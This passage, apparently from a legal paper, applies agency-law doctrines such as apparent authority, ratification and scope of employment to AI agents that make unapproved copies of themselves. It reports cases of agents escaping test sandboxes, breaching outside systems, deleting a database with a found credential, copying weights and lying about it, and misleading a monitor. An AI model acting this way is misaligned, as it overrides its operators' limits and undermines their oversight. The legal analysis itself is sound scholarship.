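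The best-known chatbot ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports her on this point. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website.

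Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, so he did not need to consider apparent authority. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decision carries limited weight elsewhere, but it shows that a company can be liable for a statement that nobody at the company approved. An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.

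The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The court ordered the clinic to stop, although the judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote in June.

City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot insisted on a mistaken answer and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user, Liang, sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and therefore cannot make a binding promise. Apparent authority would probably have led to the same result, because only the chatbot had suggested that it could offer compensation,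 and an agent's own claims are not enough to establish it.

That case suggests what apparent authority could add to Mik's simpler rule. If a business were bound by everything its tools produced, the developer might have owed Liang the money. Apparent authority protects only reasonable beliefs that the business itself encouraged. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues for using it to hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, since customers cannot tell which promises are authorized. But her opening example, taken from a social media post, would be hard for the customer to win. A shopper reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The company canceled the order and returned the deposit. A customer who had to argue for an hour probably had some idea that the company would not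 agree.

*Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), by the law firm McDermott, treats a customer's trust in an official chatbot as analogous to apparent authority, even if the chatbot cannot be an agent. The more a company does to present the chatbot as an approved way of dealing with it, the more likely a court is to hold the company to what the chatbot tells customers.

Mik's point about two parties also affects Case 4. A host that receives an online order in the shop's name may assume that the shop placed it directly. It would then have no belief about an agent's authority, and its claim would fit better under the rules for automated transactions. A host that knows it is dealing with an AI agent, perhaps because the agent said so, is more like the wholesaler taking an order from a manager. Either host would face uncertainty in an American court. Frankfurt Kurnit's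 *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes as unsettled in the United States.

### When the third party is also software

Many hosts accept orders automatically, so in Case 4 it may be that no person at the host believed anything about the agent's authority. Mik notes that apparent authority would be even harder to apply if two AI agents dealt with each other. A court could look instead at the people who set up the host's system. If they programmed it to accept any order with a valid card, they decided in advance what evidence was good enough, and the court could ask whether that decision was reasonable. This would keep the doctrine's main limit, because a host that made no serious checks could not recover just because its software flagged no problem.

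The source of the appearance would still matter. If an AI agent tells a host's sales agent "the shop has authorized me," it has only made a claim about itself, and another AI system's acceptance doesn't make the claim stronger evidence. A digital credential that the shop issued is better evidence because it is a manifestation by the principal that a machine can trace.

The software controls that Desai and Riedl favor would leave less room for mistaken beliefs, because a server could refuse every request outside a listed permission. The controls would also let a host's software check a credential in less than a second, whereas a wholesaler can't phone the shop's owner about every box of bulbs. Once such checks are common and easy, a host that skips them will find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

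Some disputes would remain, because credentials can be stolen and cancellations take time to spread. Suppose the shop cancels its agent's credential at noon, the host updates its list of canceled credentials every hour, and the agent rents a server at 12:20. The agent had no actual authority by then, but the host's records still showed the credential as valid. If an hourly update was reasonable for an order of that size, the shop would probably have to pay for the server.

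## Ratification of a copy after it is made

If the lighting shop's owner discovers that his manager has ordered 200 bulbs without permission, he can refuse them or ratify the order. The staff in Case 5 face a similar choice when they find the extra copies, although people who leave software running may not realize they are making a choice.

### The rules and their backward effect

Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency set out the American rules on ratification. A person can ratify an earlier act in words, or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. Ratification takes effect from the date of the act, so if the manager places an order on Monday and the owner ratifies it on Friday, the contract dates from Monday.

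This gives the owner an advantage. DeMott, in *Ratification*, compares the power to ratify to an option: the owner can wait to see whether the price of bulbs rises before he decides, while the wholesaler, who thinks there is a deal, may be turning other buyers away. She explains the rules as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and treating the third party fairly. The main conditions are:

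- The person who did the act was acting for the principal, or purported to be (section 4.03).
- The principal has legal capacity when it ratifies (section 4.04).
- Ratification comes before the third party withdraws, before a change in circumstances makes it unfair, and before any deadline that fixes the third party's rights (section 4.05).
- The principal knows the material facts, or knows that it doesn't know them and goes ahead anyway (section 4.06).
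- The principal accepts the whole of a single transaction, not only the parts it likes (section 4.07).

Under section 4.08, a principal who gives a third party the false impression that it has ratified an act may be unable to deny the ratification later. If the shop's staff told their cloud host that the extra copies were fine, and the host bought more hardware as a result, the shop could lose the right to say that it never approved them.

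Read literally, section 4.03 may exclude software, because software is not a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company, AC Referral, had broken a federal law on unwanted calls and messages. The court held that four of the five defendants could not have ratified AC Referral's acts, because the company was not their agent and had not purported to be. A court that used agency law by analogy would avoid this problem by asking whether the shop could have ratified the copying if a human manager had done it.

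### When leaving copies running becomes consent

The staff in Case 5 had told the agent never to run more than two copies. They found four, so at least two had no actual authority, but nobody then said anything about them.

According to DeMott, a principal who learns what an agent has done and stays silent has not yet agreed to it, even if the principal knows every material fact. Courts look for further evidence of consent, such as a benefit the principal kept or past dealings in which silence meant yes. *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas case about apparent authority, quotes a Restatement comment under which silence can count when a reasonable person would have objected to the conclusion others would draw from it. If the cloud host wrote to ask whether the shop wanted four copies, and the staff read the message and ignored it for a month, their silence would start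 to look like consent.

American courts have held principals to contracts because of their later silence. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris examines fifteen Supreme Court cases that developed the doctrine and asks how it can fit with the ordinary rule that nobody owes a contractual duty without showing assent. He concludes that ratification belongs to agency law.

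Conduct is usually more revealing. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a 1972 California case that allows a court to infer ratification from conduct "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" except approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve. South African law may protect principals the most. As DeMott describes it, a court there will find ratification only if an intention to ratify is the sole reasonable explanation for the principal's conduct.

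Staff who send customers' questions to the extra copies, or raise the cloud budget to pay for them, have probably ratified the copying under any of these tests. Leaving the copies running is more ambiguous. It isn't quite the same as silence, because the copies keep working for the shop and the staff could stop them with one command. A manager who knows about the copies and lets them run for weeks will have trouble arguing that he or she didn't consent.

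By contrast, suppose the staff leave the copies up for only an hour while they save the logs and check whether a sudden shutdown would lose any customers' orders. They have an obvious reason for waiting that has nothing to do with approval. A short note saying "investigating, do not treat as approved" would make the reason for the delay easier to prove later, and would still help if the investigation took two days.

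Someone may also keep a benefit without meaning to approve the act that produced it. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to decide that without investigating the facts further, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking money from the fund would approve the settlement. Similarly, a shop that keeps the income from sales the extra copies handled hasn't necessarily approved the copies, since it may just not want to cancel its customers' orders.

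It also matters who at the shop found the copies. A night-shift employee who sees four copies on a dashboard and goes back to her work has not made a decision for the shop, unless the shop gave her the power to make such decisions. If the owner or the head of IT makes the decision, American law does not require them to tell anyone outside the business, but German and South African law require the principal to tell the agent or the third party.

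### What the staff must know

DeMott counts ratification among the kinds of consent that need the most detail. The principal must know the material facts, and an approval that doesn't specify the conduct is ineffective. An email saying "whatever is running, leave it" would probably fail on both grounds.

At least four facts seem material to ratifying copies of an AI agent. The staff need to know how many copies there are, because they had set a limit on the number. They need to know where the copies are running, because that determines whether the staff can shut them down. They also need to know what each copy can access, because approving one that can read customers' records or spend money is different from approving one that only watches the website. Finally, they need to know whether the copies can make more copies, because if so, the number they approve may soon be out of date.

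Suppose the staff find four copies and decide to keep them, without knowing that a fifth is running on an outside host. They have not ratified the fifth copy. Their ratification of the other four is also doubtful, because the hidden copy suggests that the agent was getting around their limit, and staff who knew this might have shut everything down.

A principal's ignorance does not always prevent ratification. In the AC Referral case, the fifth defendant had an agency relationship with the company, but the court found that it had not ratified the violation because it did not know about it and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. If the shop's cloud bill listed five copies and the staff didn't bother to look for the fifth, a court could decide that they had accepted the risk of being wrong.

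Ratification is harder to apply when the shop itself wants to rely on it. Section 4.06 protects principals from commitments they did not understand, so in a contract dispute the shop would be the one pleading ignorance. Under an approval rule, the shop might instead say that it stands by its decision, including the hidden copy. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because the rule is presumably meant to ensure that a human understands what he or she is approving.

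### Keeping two copies and rejecting two

The staff can always shut down two of the four copies, but it is less clear whether they can ratify the other two and treat the two they shut down as unauthorized for the week they ran.

If the agent started the copies one at a time, each start is a separate act, so the staff can ratify some and reject others. They might not need to ratify the first two, which were arguably within the limit. If the agent started all four with a single command, the staff must probably ratify all of them or none, because under section 4.07 a principal may not ratify only part of a single transaction.

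DeMott explains the rule against partial ratification on the ground that it would hold the third party to a contract on terms it never agreed to. That reason is weaker here, because a cloud host that rents out computing power by the hour has little interest in which copies the shop approves, provided someone pays for all of them. A court might therefore let the staff ratify only part of the command, as long as they paid the whole bill.

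Principals could not keep what a copy obtained while disowning how the copy obtained it. If an extra copy of a shop's AI system sold lamps by falsely telling customers they were waterproof, and the shop ratified the sales, the shop would also be responsible for the false statement.

### The result in Case 5

The facts given in Case 5 are not enough to establish ratification, because they do not show who found the copies, what that person knew or why nobody acted. If that person was in charge of the system, knew the material facts and put the copies to work for several more days, a court would probably find that the shop had ratified them. In a dispute about the bill, the week that passed before the discovery would not prevent ratification, because the host was not waiting for an answer and loses nothing if the shop accepts the charges.

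If the staff decide to keep the copies, the copies run with the shop's permission from then on, apart from any ratification. Past dealings can also support implied authority, so if the staff leave four copies running and say nothing, the agent could more plausibly treat the limit of two as relaxed the next time the website is busy. Staff who want to keep these four copies without setting a precedent should restate the limit.

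### Whether the agent in Case 4 acted for the shop

The staff in Case 4 might later decide they like having a copy on the outside host and want to ratify the agent's order. Under Section 4.03, they can do so only if the agent acted or purported to act for the shop, and an agent trying to avoid being switched off may have been acting only for itself.

The leading English case on this condition is *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant*, which the House of Lords decided in 1901. Keighley had authorized Roberts, a corn merchant in Wakefield, to buy wheat at a certain price jointly for himself and the firm. Chest of Books' *Story Case* gives the sequence of events. Roberts bought nothing by May 11, the last day allowed. Two days later he bought wheat from Durant at a higher price, in his own name, privately intending to share it with Keighley. The firm agreed to this the next day. Then the price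 fell and Roberts and Keighley refused delivery, so Durant sued Keighley for its loss.

The Court of Appeal thought Keighley could be liable. It reasoned that ratification is equivalent to permission in advance, and that a principal who gives permission in advance is liable even if the seller has never heard of the principal. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed, in eight separate opinions. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) sets out the Lords' reasons, among them the fear that contracts would come to depend on an agent's secret thoughts. Lord Brampton complained that merchants would have to learn "the doubtful science of thought-reading".

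Rochvarg thinks the rule is wrong. He points out that the Law Lords did not distinguish between a hidden principal who wants to enforce a contract and one who wants to escape it, as Keighley did. American law has since moved toward his view. The second Restatement followed *Keighley*, but the third lets a hidden principal ratify, on the ground that the choice should belong to the principal. The agent must still have acted on the principal's behalf.

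If the agent in Case 4 gave the shop's name when it ordered the server from the host, it purported to act for the shop, and the shop can probably ratify the order in either country, whatever the agent's motive. If it gave an invented name, the shop cannot ratify under *Keighley*, because nothing connected the order to the shop except, at most, the card used to pay for it.

An American court would also have to decide whether the agent was in fact acting for the shop. An agent that copies itself to survive a shutdown is working against a decision the shop has just made, so it is hard to describe the agent as acting on the shop's behalf. But it may also have calculated that the website would fail without it. The only direct evidence would be the agent's written reasoning, which may be unreliable.

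English law has good reason not to make courts ask what an agent privately intended. In a 2016 case, *The Magellan Spirit*, quoted in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*, the judge refused to let contractual rights depend on a private intention that the supposed agent had not even told the supposed principal about, because he thought this would cause "wholly unacceptable uncertainty". Lord Brampton's objection to thought-reading applies at least as strongly to a language model as to a corn merchant.

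The shop could ratify the order without approving the copy. It could accept the host's bill, keep the server and delete the copy running on it.

### Why ratification does not cure a breach

Suppose the shop in Case 5 did ratify the copies with full knowledge, and an approval rule was in force throughout. The shop's lawyers will argue that the law now treats the copies as authorized from the start, so no copy was ever unapproved and there was no breach.

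The legal fiction that ratification takes effect retroactively lets the shop and the people it deals with settle who owes what without renegotiating. An approval rule is meant instead to make someone decide whether a copy should exist before it can do damage. In Case 5 the extra copies ran for a week without that decision, so nothing the staff did afterwards could fulfil the rule's purpose.

Accepting late approval would also give the shop the option DeMott describes. The shop could let its agent copy itself freely, wait to see how each copy behaved, and approve the ones that caused no trouble. American law doesn't require a principal to announce that it has ratified, so the shop could even claim that somebody had quietly approved the copies weeks earlier, and a regulator would find that claim very hard to disprove.

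The wording of a rule can determine whether later approval counts. *Authorization By Ratification*, an old textbook chapter on Chest of Books, explains that ratification must take whatever form the law requires for permission in advance. The Beijing statement requires explicit approval and assistance. Staff who silently left the copies running would not have given explicit approval, and they could not assist with copying that was already finished.

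### What forgery cases add

Courts have long refused to let people ratify certain acts. In *Brook v. Hook*, an English case from 1871, someone forged Hook's name on a promissory note, a written promise to pay. According to an Illinois opinion on cite.case.law, Hook told the holder in writing, before the note was due, that he accepted responsibility for it. The court held that this ratification had no effect.

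Two explanations of the result have different implications for AI agents. One is that a forger pretends to be the person whose name he signs and does not act for anybody, so there is no agent's act to ratify. An English judge adopted this view in a later case about forged checks, *Greenwood v Martins Bank Limited* (on judy.legal), while accepting that the victim could still "adopt" the forgery. This explanation doesn't help much against the shop in Case 5, where the agent worked openly for the shop and impersonated no one. It could matter in Case 4 if the agent filled in the host's form as though it were the owner.

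The other explanation is that approval can supply missing authority but can't fix any other defect in an act. Chest of Books' *The Elements Essential To Ratification* gives forgery as its example of an act that is void for reasons other than lack of authority. In 1888 an Indiana court grouped forged documents with contracts that violate a criminal statute, and wrote that ratifying either "involves altogether different principles" (CounselStack's *Henry v. Heeb*). If an approval rule is a criminal statute, this reasoning suggests that the shop can agree to pay for the copies but can't undo the offense.

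The shop could reasonably answer that a forged signature is wrong whether or not the victim minds, while an unapproved copy is wrong only because nobody approved it, a defect that ratification removes. Courts also disagree about whether a forgery can be ratified. In the Illinois case *Mariett Livings et al. v. John Wiler*, the court held that a person could adopt a forged document so fully that it bound him as if he had signed it. *Brook v. Hook* therefore mainly shows that ratification has limits, but doesn't establish that a rule requiring approval for copies is one of them.

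### Approval that comes after a deadline

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994) is closer to the problem, because the Commission, too, lacked permission. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, lost a case in an appeals court on October 22, 1993, and had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review it. It filed its petition on January 18, two days before the deadline. But it needed the approval of the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, and he did not give it until May 26.

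The Court dismissed the petition. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that agency law presumably governed the question, and that under it the approval came too late. He relied on an older rule that a person who ratifies an act must be able to do it both when it is done and when he ratifies it. By May, the Solicitor General could no longer have filed a petition himself. If his approval could take effect from January, he could extend a deadline set by Congress indefinitely.

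The comparison with copying is good but imperfect. The shop in Case 5 could lawfully have ordered two more copies on the day its staff found the extra ones, so it passes the test that the Solicitor General failed. The deadline is a stronger parallel. A ban on copying "without approval" most naturally means without approval when the copy is made, and if the shop could approve a copy later, it would decide for itself how long its agent could go without approval. But a court would have to read that deadline into the ban, whereas the FEC's deadline was in the statute.

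The Court acknowledged a contrary New Jersey decision that let a city ratify a lawsuit after the time for suing had expired. It also cited an Arizona case that resembles Case 5 a little more. A police chief had dismissed an officer, and the city council tried to ratify the dismissal only after the officer sued. The Arizona court held the attempt invalid.

Ratification can be useful in public law. The appeals court had ruled that the FEC's membership was unconstitutional because it included two nonvoting officials from Congress. The FEC reports that it responded by removing them and ratifying the earlier body's regulations, audits and lawsuits. The FEC wanted to keep past decisions in force, and its ratification involved no missed filing date of the kind that defeated the petition. Ratification is less useful under an approval rule meant to stop unreviewed copies, because review can prevent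 a copy only if it happens before the copy is made.

### What later approval can still change

Later approval should still often affect the penalty. Staff who find extra copies, examine them the same day and keep them for good reasons have behaved better than staff who never look. A judge could also fairly treat the breach as minor if any sensible person would have approved the copies beforehand.

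Later approval can also be evidence of what an instruction meant. DeMott notes that ratification can clear up uncertainty about how far an agent's authority originally went. In Case 2, the staff never mentioned copies. If they see the three copies and say "good, that's what we wanted," their reaction is evidence that the original instruction covered them. It is weaker evidence if they say it only after a regulator has called.

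Ratification matters most for the future. Once someone with the power to decide has knowingly kept a copy, the business can't claim that the copy belongs to nobody, and there is a person to supervise it and, if necessary, shut it down. A regulator could require a decision on whether to keep a copy. German contract law offers a useful model. The third party may demand that the principal say whether it ratifies, and failure to answer within two weeks counts as refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated failure to answer as ratification, but a later version reversed this. Refusal is the safer default for copies because a business that ignored the demand would have to shut them down.

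A shop should still think carefully before announcing that it has ratified anything. DeMott observes that in the United States, the parties who rely on ratification are almost always third parties rather than principals. Injured people use it to hold an employer liable for an agent's wrongdoing, sometimes with punitive damages. If the shop tells a regulator that it approved the extra copies, and one of them leaked a customer's records, the customer will quote that statement in a lawsuit. The shop could reply that it approved the copy but not everything the copy did, and that it didn't know about the leak. That reply is weaker if the staff learned of the leak and kept the copy running.

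Because ratification requires knowledge, the doctrine also gives businesses a reason not to look for copies. Other duties counter that incentive. Blycha and colleagues argue, mostly from Australian, British and American company law, that directors must take reasonable steps to find out what is happening in their companies, so they ought to know about harm from unapproved AI agents. A business that rejects every extra copy as soon as it finds it may still be liable for what the copy did before then, under rules that do not depend on ratification.

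## Copies made beyond the agent's authority

Whether the agent had authority to make a copy is a separate question from whether the principal is legally responsible for it even without that authority. Lawyers might say that a copy the shop never approved was "beyond the scope", but that phrase doesn't distinguish between the two questions.

Suppose the lighting shop employs a delivery driver and tells him never to go faster than 50 miles an hour. He drives at 70 to finish his round and hits a cyclist. The driver had no authority to go that fast, but the shop will almost certainly have to compensate the cyclist.

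### Authority and scope of employment

By speeding, the driver broke his duty under section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency to stay within his actual authority, so the shop could dismiss him and might recover some of its loss from him. But he owes this duty to the shop, so breaking it does not weaken the cyclist's claim.

The cyclist would rely on section 7.07, which makes an employer liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee is within that scope when doing assigned work or engaging in conduct that the employer controls. An act is outside it if it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The section applies only to agents whose manner of working the principal controls or has the right to control, which excludes most independent contractors.

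The exception comes from an English case from 1834, *Joel v. Morison*. A cart driven by Morison's servant knocked Joel down in a London street and broke a bone in his leg. Morison's witnesses suggested that the cart had no reason to be in that part of the city, and the servants may have gone out of their way to visit a friend. Baron Parke told the jury that Morison was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, even against Morison's implied commands, but not if the servant was on "a frolic of his own". The jury awarded Joel £30, and American courts still distinguish detours from frolics.

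### A forbidden copy that does the shop's work

At least two of the four copies in Case 3 had no actual authority. Suppose one of them answers a customer's question by sending her another customer's address and order history. The copy is dealing with the shop's customers from the shop's cloud account, and the staff can shut it down at any time. If a human employee had sent the same message, a court would probably find that she was doing her job badly and hold the shop liable.

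The ban on extra copies would not change that. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed cards forbidding them to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival and damaged its bus. The company had to pay because the driver was still doing the work it employed him to do. A limit on the number of copies is likewise an instruction about how to keep the website running, so the shop can still be responsible for a copy that breaks it.

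Section 7.07 does not fit software exactly, because it requires a tort by the employee and software owes nobody a duty of care. A court applying it by analogy would have to ask whether a person who disclosed the records in the same circumstances would have been careless.

*Acting with AI* raises a different objection. It compares someone who gives an AI agent only a goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. Because the client doesn't choose the contractor's methods and generally isn't liable for them, the paper would look first to the developer or the business that gave the agent its powers. The comparison works fairly well for a traveler who asks an agent to book a flight, but less well for the shop, which deployed the agent itself, limited how many copies it could run and could stop any of them. Under section 7.07, a right to control the work is enough to make someone an employee,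 even if the employer seldom uses that right.

If the agent is an instrumentality, the disclosure is the shop's own act, whatever the staff had told the software. But people are not automatically liable for every accident involving their tools. In an ordinary negligence claim, the customer would have to show that the shop was careless, perhaps because it relied on a written limit when it could have blocked a third copy in its cloud settings. Section 7.07 requires no fault by the employer, so for injuries of this kind the shop may be better off if the court treats its agent as a tool.

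### "We told it not to"

If an approval rule carries a criminal penalty, a company whose agent broke it will probably argue that the agent disobeyed instructions. A federal appeals court rejected a similar defense in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972). Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions and asked their suppliers to contribute. The hotels agreed to favor suppliers who paid and buy less from the others, which amounted to a boycott under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute.

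The manager and assistant manager of Hilton's Portland hotel testified that they had twice told their purchasing agent to take no part. He confirmed this but admitted still threatening a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business. He said he had been angry with the supplier's representative.

The court upheld the company's conviction. It held that, as a general rule, a corporation is liable under the Sherman Act for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if they act against company policy and express instructions. Hilton had left the choice of suppliers entirely to the purchasing agent. It could not avoid liability by issuing instructions unless it also enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The judges reasoned that antitrust violations usually benefit the company and that the individuals responsible are hard to identify, so punishing the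 company deters violations more effectively.

By this standard, a ban in a system prompt is a poor defense for a developer that also gave the agent the means to ignore it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS had given a coding agent explicit safety rules. When the agent ran into a login problem, it found a more powerful credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database. This took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform required no confirmation. The agent made no copies, but the incident was otherwise much like Case 3 because nothing enforced the written prohibition.

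*Hilton* has limits as a precedent for AI. The court interpreted one statute, and the purchasing agent was a person who could form the intent that most crimes require. A court could not simply treat a program's output as the company's intent. If a statute punished only companies that knowingly allowed copying, a ban that the company had made a real effort to enforce would be good evidence of innocence. But if the statute punished any copy made without approval, the ban could help the prosecution by showing that nobody had approved the copy.

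### Agents that went past their instructions in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gone further than anyone wanted. None reported that an agent had copied itself to an outside computer, so the incidents are much better evidence of how agents treat limits than of how often they copy themselves.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The models had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to confine them to an environment without direct internet access, but they got around the isolation, reached the internet and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI called this an unprecedented cyber incident and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

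OpenAI's fuller August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), classed the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a message board and shared what they found. One hesitated because its instructions concerned the test target and Hugging Face was an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, which the first took as authorization. Under agency law, the post would confer no authority because it did not come from the principal.

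A human tester who did the same would have had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems. She would probably still have been acting within the scope of her employment, since she was looking for the answers her employer had told her to find. Some of the agents are harder to classify, because they stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and gained access for the group.

OpenAI describes agents copying data but no agent copying itself, although it does not explicitly rule this out. A blog post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that the company should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere, though it concedes that one is not very likely. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. A copy that nobody could find would be harder to deal with.

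OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The prompts had told Claude to find secret information in a fictional company's network and set no limits on where it could look. They also described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. One model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

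Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident from January, it instead attributed the models' behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The July report states that Claude did not copy itself out in the first three incidents, and the September account describes a single instance working alone in each of the four.

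The words "no internet access" describe the environment and do not forbid anything, so the Anthropic incidents resemble Case 2 more than Case 3. A human tester with the same prompt would have had permission to attack the simulation. Once she knew that a stranger's company was real, she could not reasonably have thought that this permission covered it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the year's incidents as alike, since OpenAI's agents found a way out while Anthropic's were connected by accident. He thinks the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

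Irregular, the security company that ran the test environments in Anthropic's first three incidents, published a controlled experiment, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, in September. One open-weight model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent had to maintain. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent trained the shared model further and replaced the old version with the new one, which changed the application and every later instance of the agent.

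Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification" and treats it as a control problem, because training a model and deploying it may each be legitimate, but nobody had separately authorized the lasting changes that the two produced together. In further tests, one retrained model could repeat sensitive information from its training data, and another lost a refusal it had learned. A careful engineer would probably have asked before replacing a model that other services relied on.

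The agent in this experiment replaced a model instead of adding a running copy, so a rule against unauthorized self-replication would not cover it. The Beijing statement might cover it, because that statement also applies to systems that improve themselves.

### Case 4 and the agent's purpose

Suppose the unauthorized copy in Case 4, running on its outside host, sends so many requests to another company's website that the site fails. That company wants the shop to pay for its lost sales, a claim separate from the host's claim for its bill.

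Under section 7.07, the result depends largely on whether the agent intended to serve any purpose of the shop. The word "any" favors the injured company, since an employee who acts partly for selfish reasons can still be within the scope of employment. Suppose the shop's manager learns she is about to lose her job and moves the website to a friend's computer. She was serving the shop, even if she did it badly, if she wanted to keep orders coming in during the changeover, but she was on a frolic if she only wanted to hold on to the customer list. A court could question her and decide whether to believe her.

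As with ratification, it is much harder to tell whether an AI agent meant to serve the shop or only to avoid being shut down, because the same actions fit both explanations. Fortune mentions an experiment where Claude 3 Opus, an older model, copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it. That sounds like self-preservation, but researchers have seen such behavior in models they had strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and an employee who goes too far in pursuing an assigned goal is usually still within the scope of employment.

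Anthropic's two reviews show how uncertain findings about a model's beliefs can be. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. By then its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changed the evidence given to the models, and examined their internal activity. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did little to change the behavior of one model, Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Examining its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements might not match its internal state. A court hearing a claim against a lighting shop would have far less evidence to work with.

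*Acting with AI* proposes that a court read the agent's log for a chain of stated subgoals or actions connecting the user's goal to the harmful step, instead of trying to determine the agent's state of mind. If the court found such a chain, the step was an unauthorized means to an authorized end. In the paper's example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. If there is no such chain, the agent has substituted a new goal and is on a frolic. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer faces strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

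The extra copies in Case 3 would be an unauthorized means, because the agent made them to keep the website running. The copy in Case 4 may or may not be one. A log entry such as "move before the shutdown so that orders keep arriving" would be evidence that the agent made the copy to carry out its assigned task.

But the agent writes much of the log itself. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Such reasoning might also persuade a judge. The record of the agent's commands is probably more reliable evidence than its explanations, but the commands alone may not show why it made the copy.

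The instrumentality view treats the agent as a tool, which cannot go on a frolic, so no one needs to find a purpose. The injured company would instead ask whether the shop had been careless, for example by announcing the shutdown before it removed the agent's access to payment details and outside hosts. It might also sue the developer if the agent had a known tendency to resist being switched off. California has moved in the same direction with AB 316, a 2025 statute. According to *Acting with AI*, the statute prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defense in itself. A Californian shop that argued its agent had gone on a frolic would have to explain how its argument differed from the defense the statute rules out.

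### The FTC chairman and the tort proposals

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also rejects the idea that AI agents are independent actors. Brinsa reports that at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

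The year's incidents only partly support Ferguson's factual claim. Anthropic's models did stay with the task they were given, but the PocketOS agent broke written rules, and OpenAI described its models' actions as misaligned with their tasks. Ferguson's legal position can still hold, since a malfunctioning tool is still a tool, but it leaves open who should answer for the malfunction. Brinsa notes that as a commissioner in 2024 Ferguson opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to generate fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. On that reasoning, a developer would not be responsible for an unapproved copy merely because its agent was able to make one. No statute or court decision yet adopts his view.

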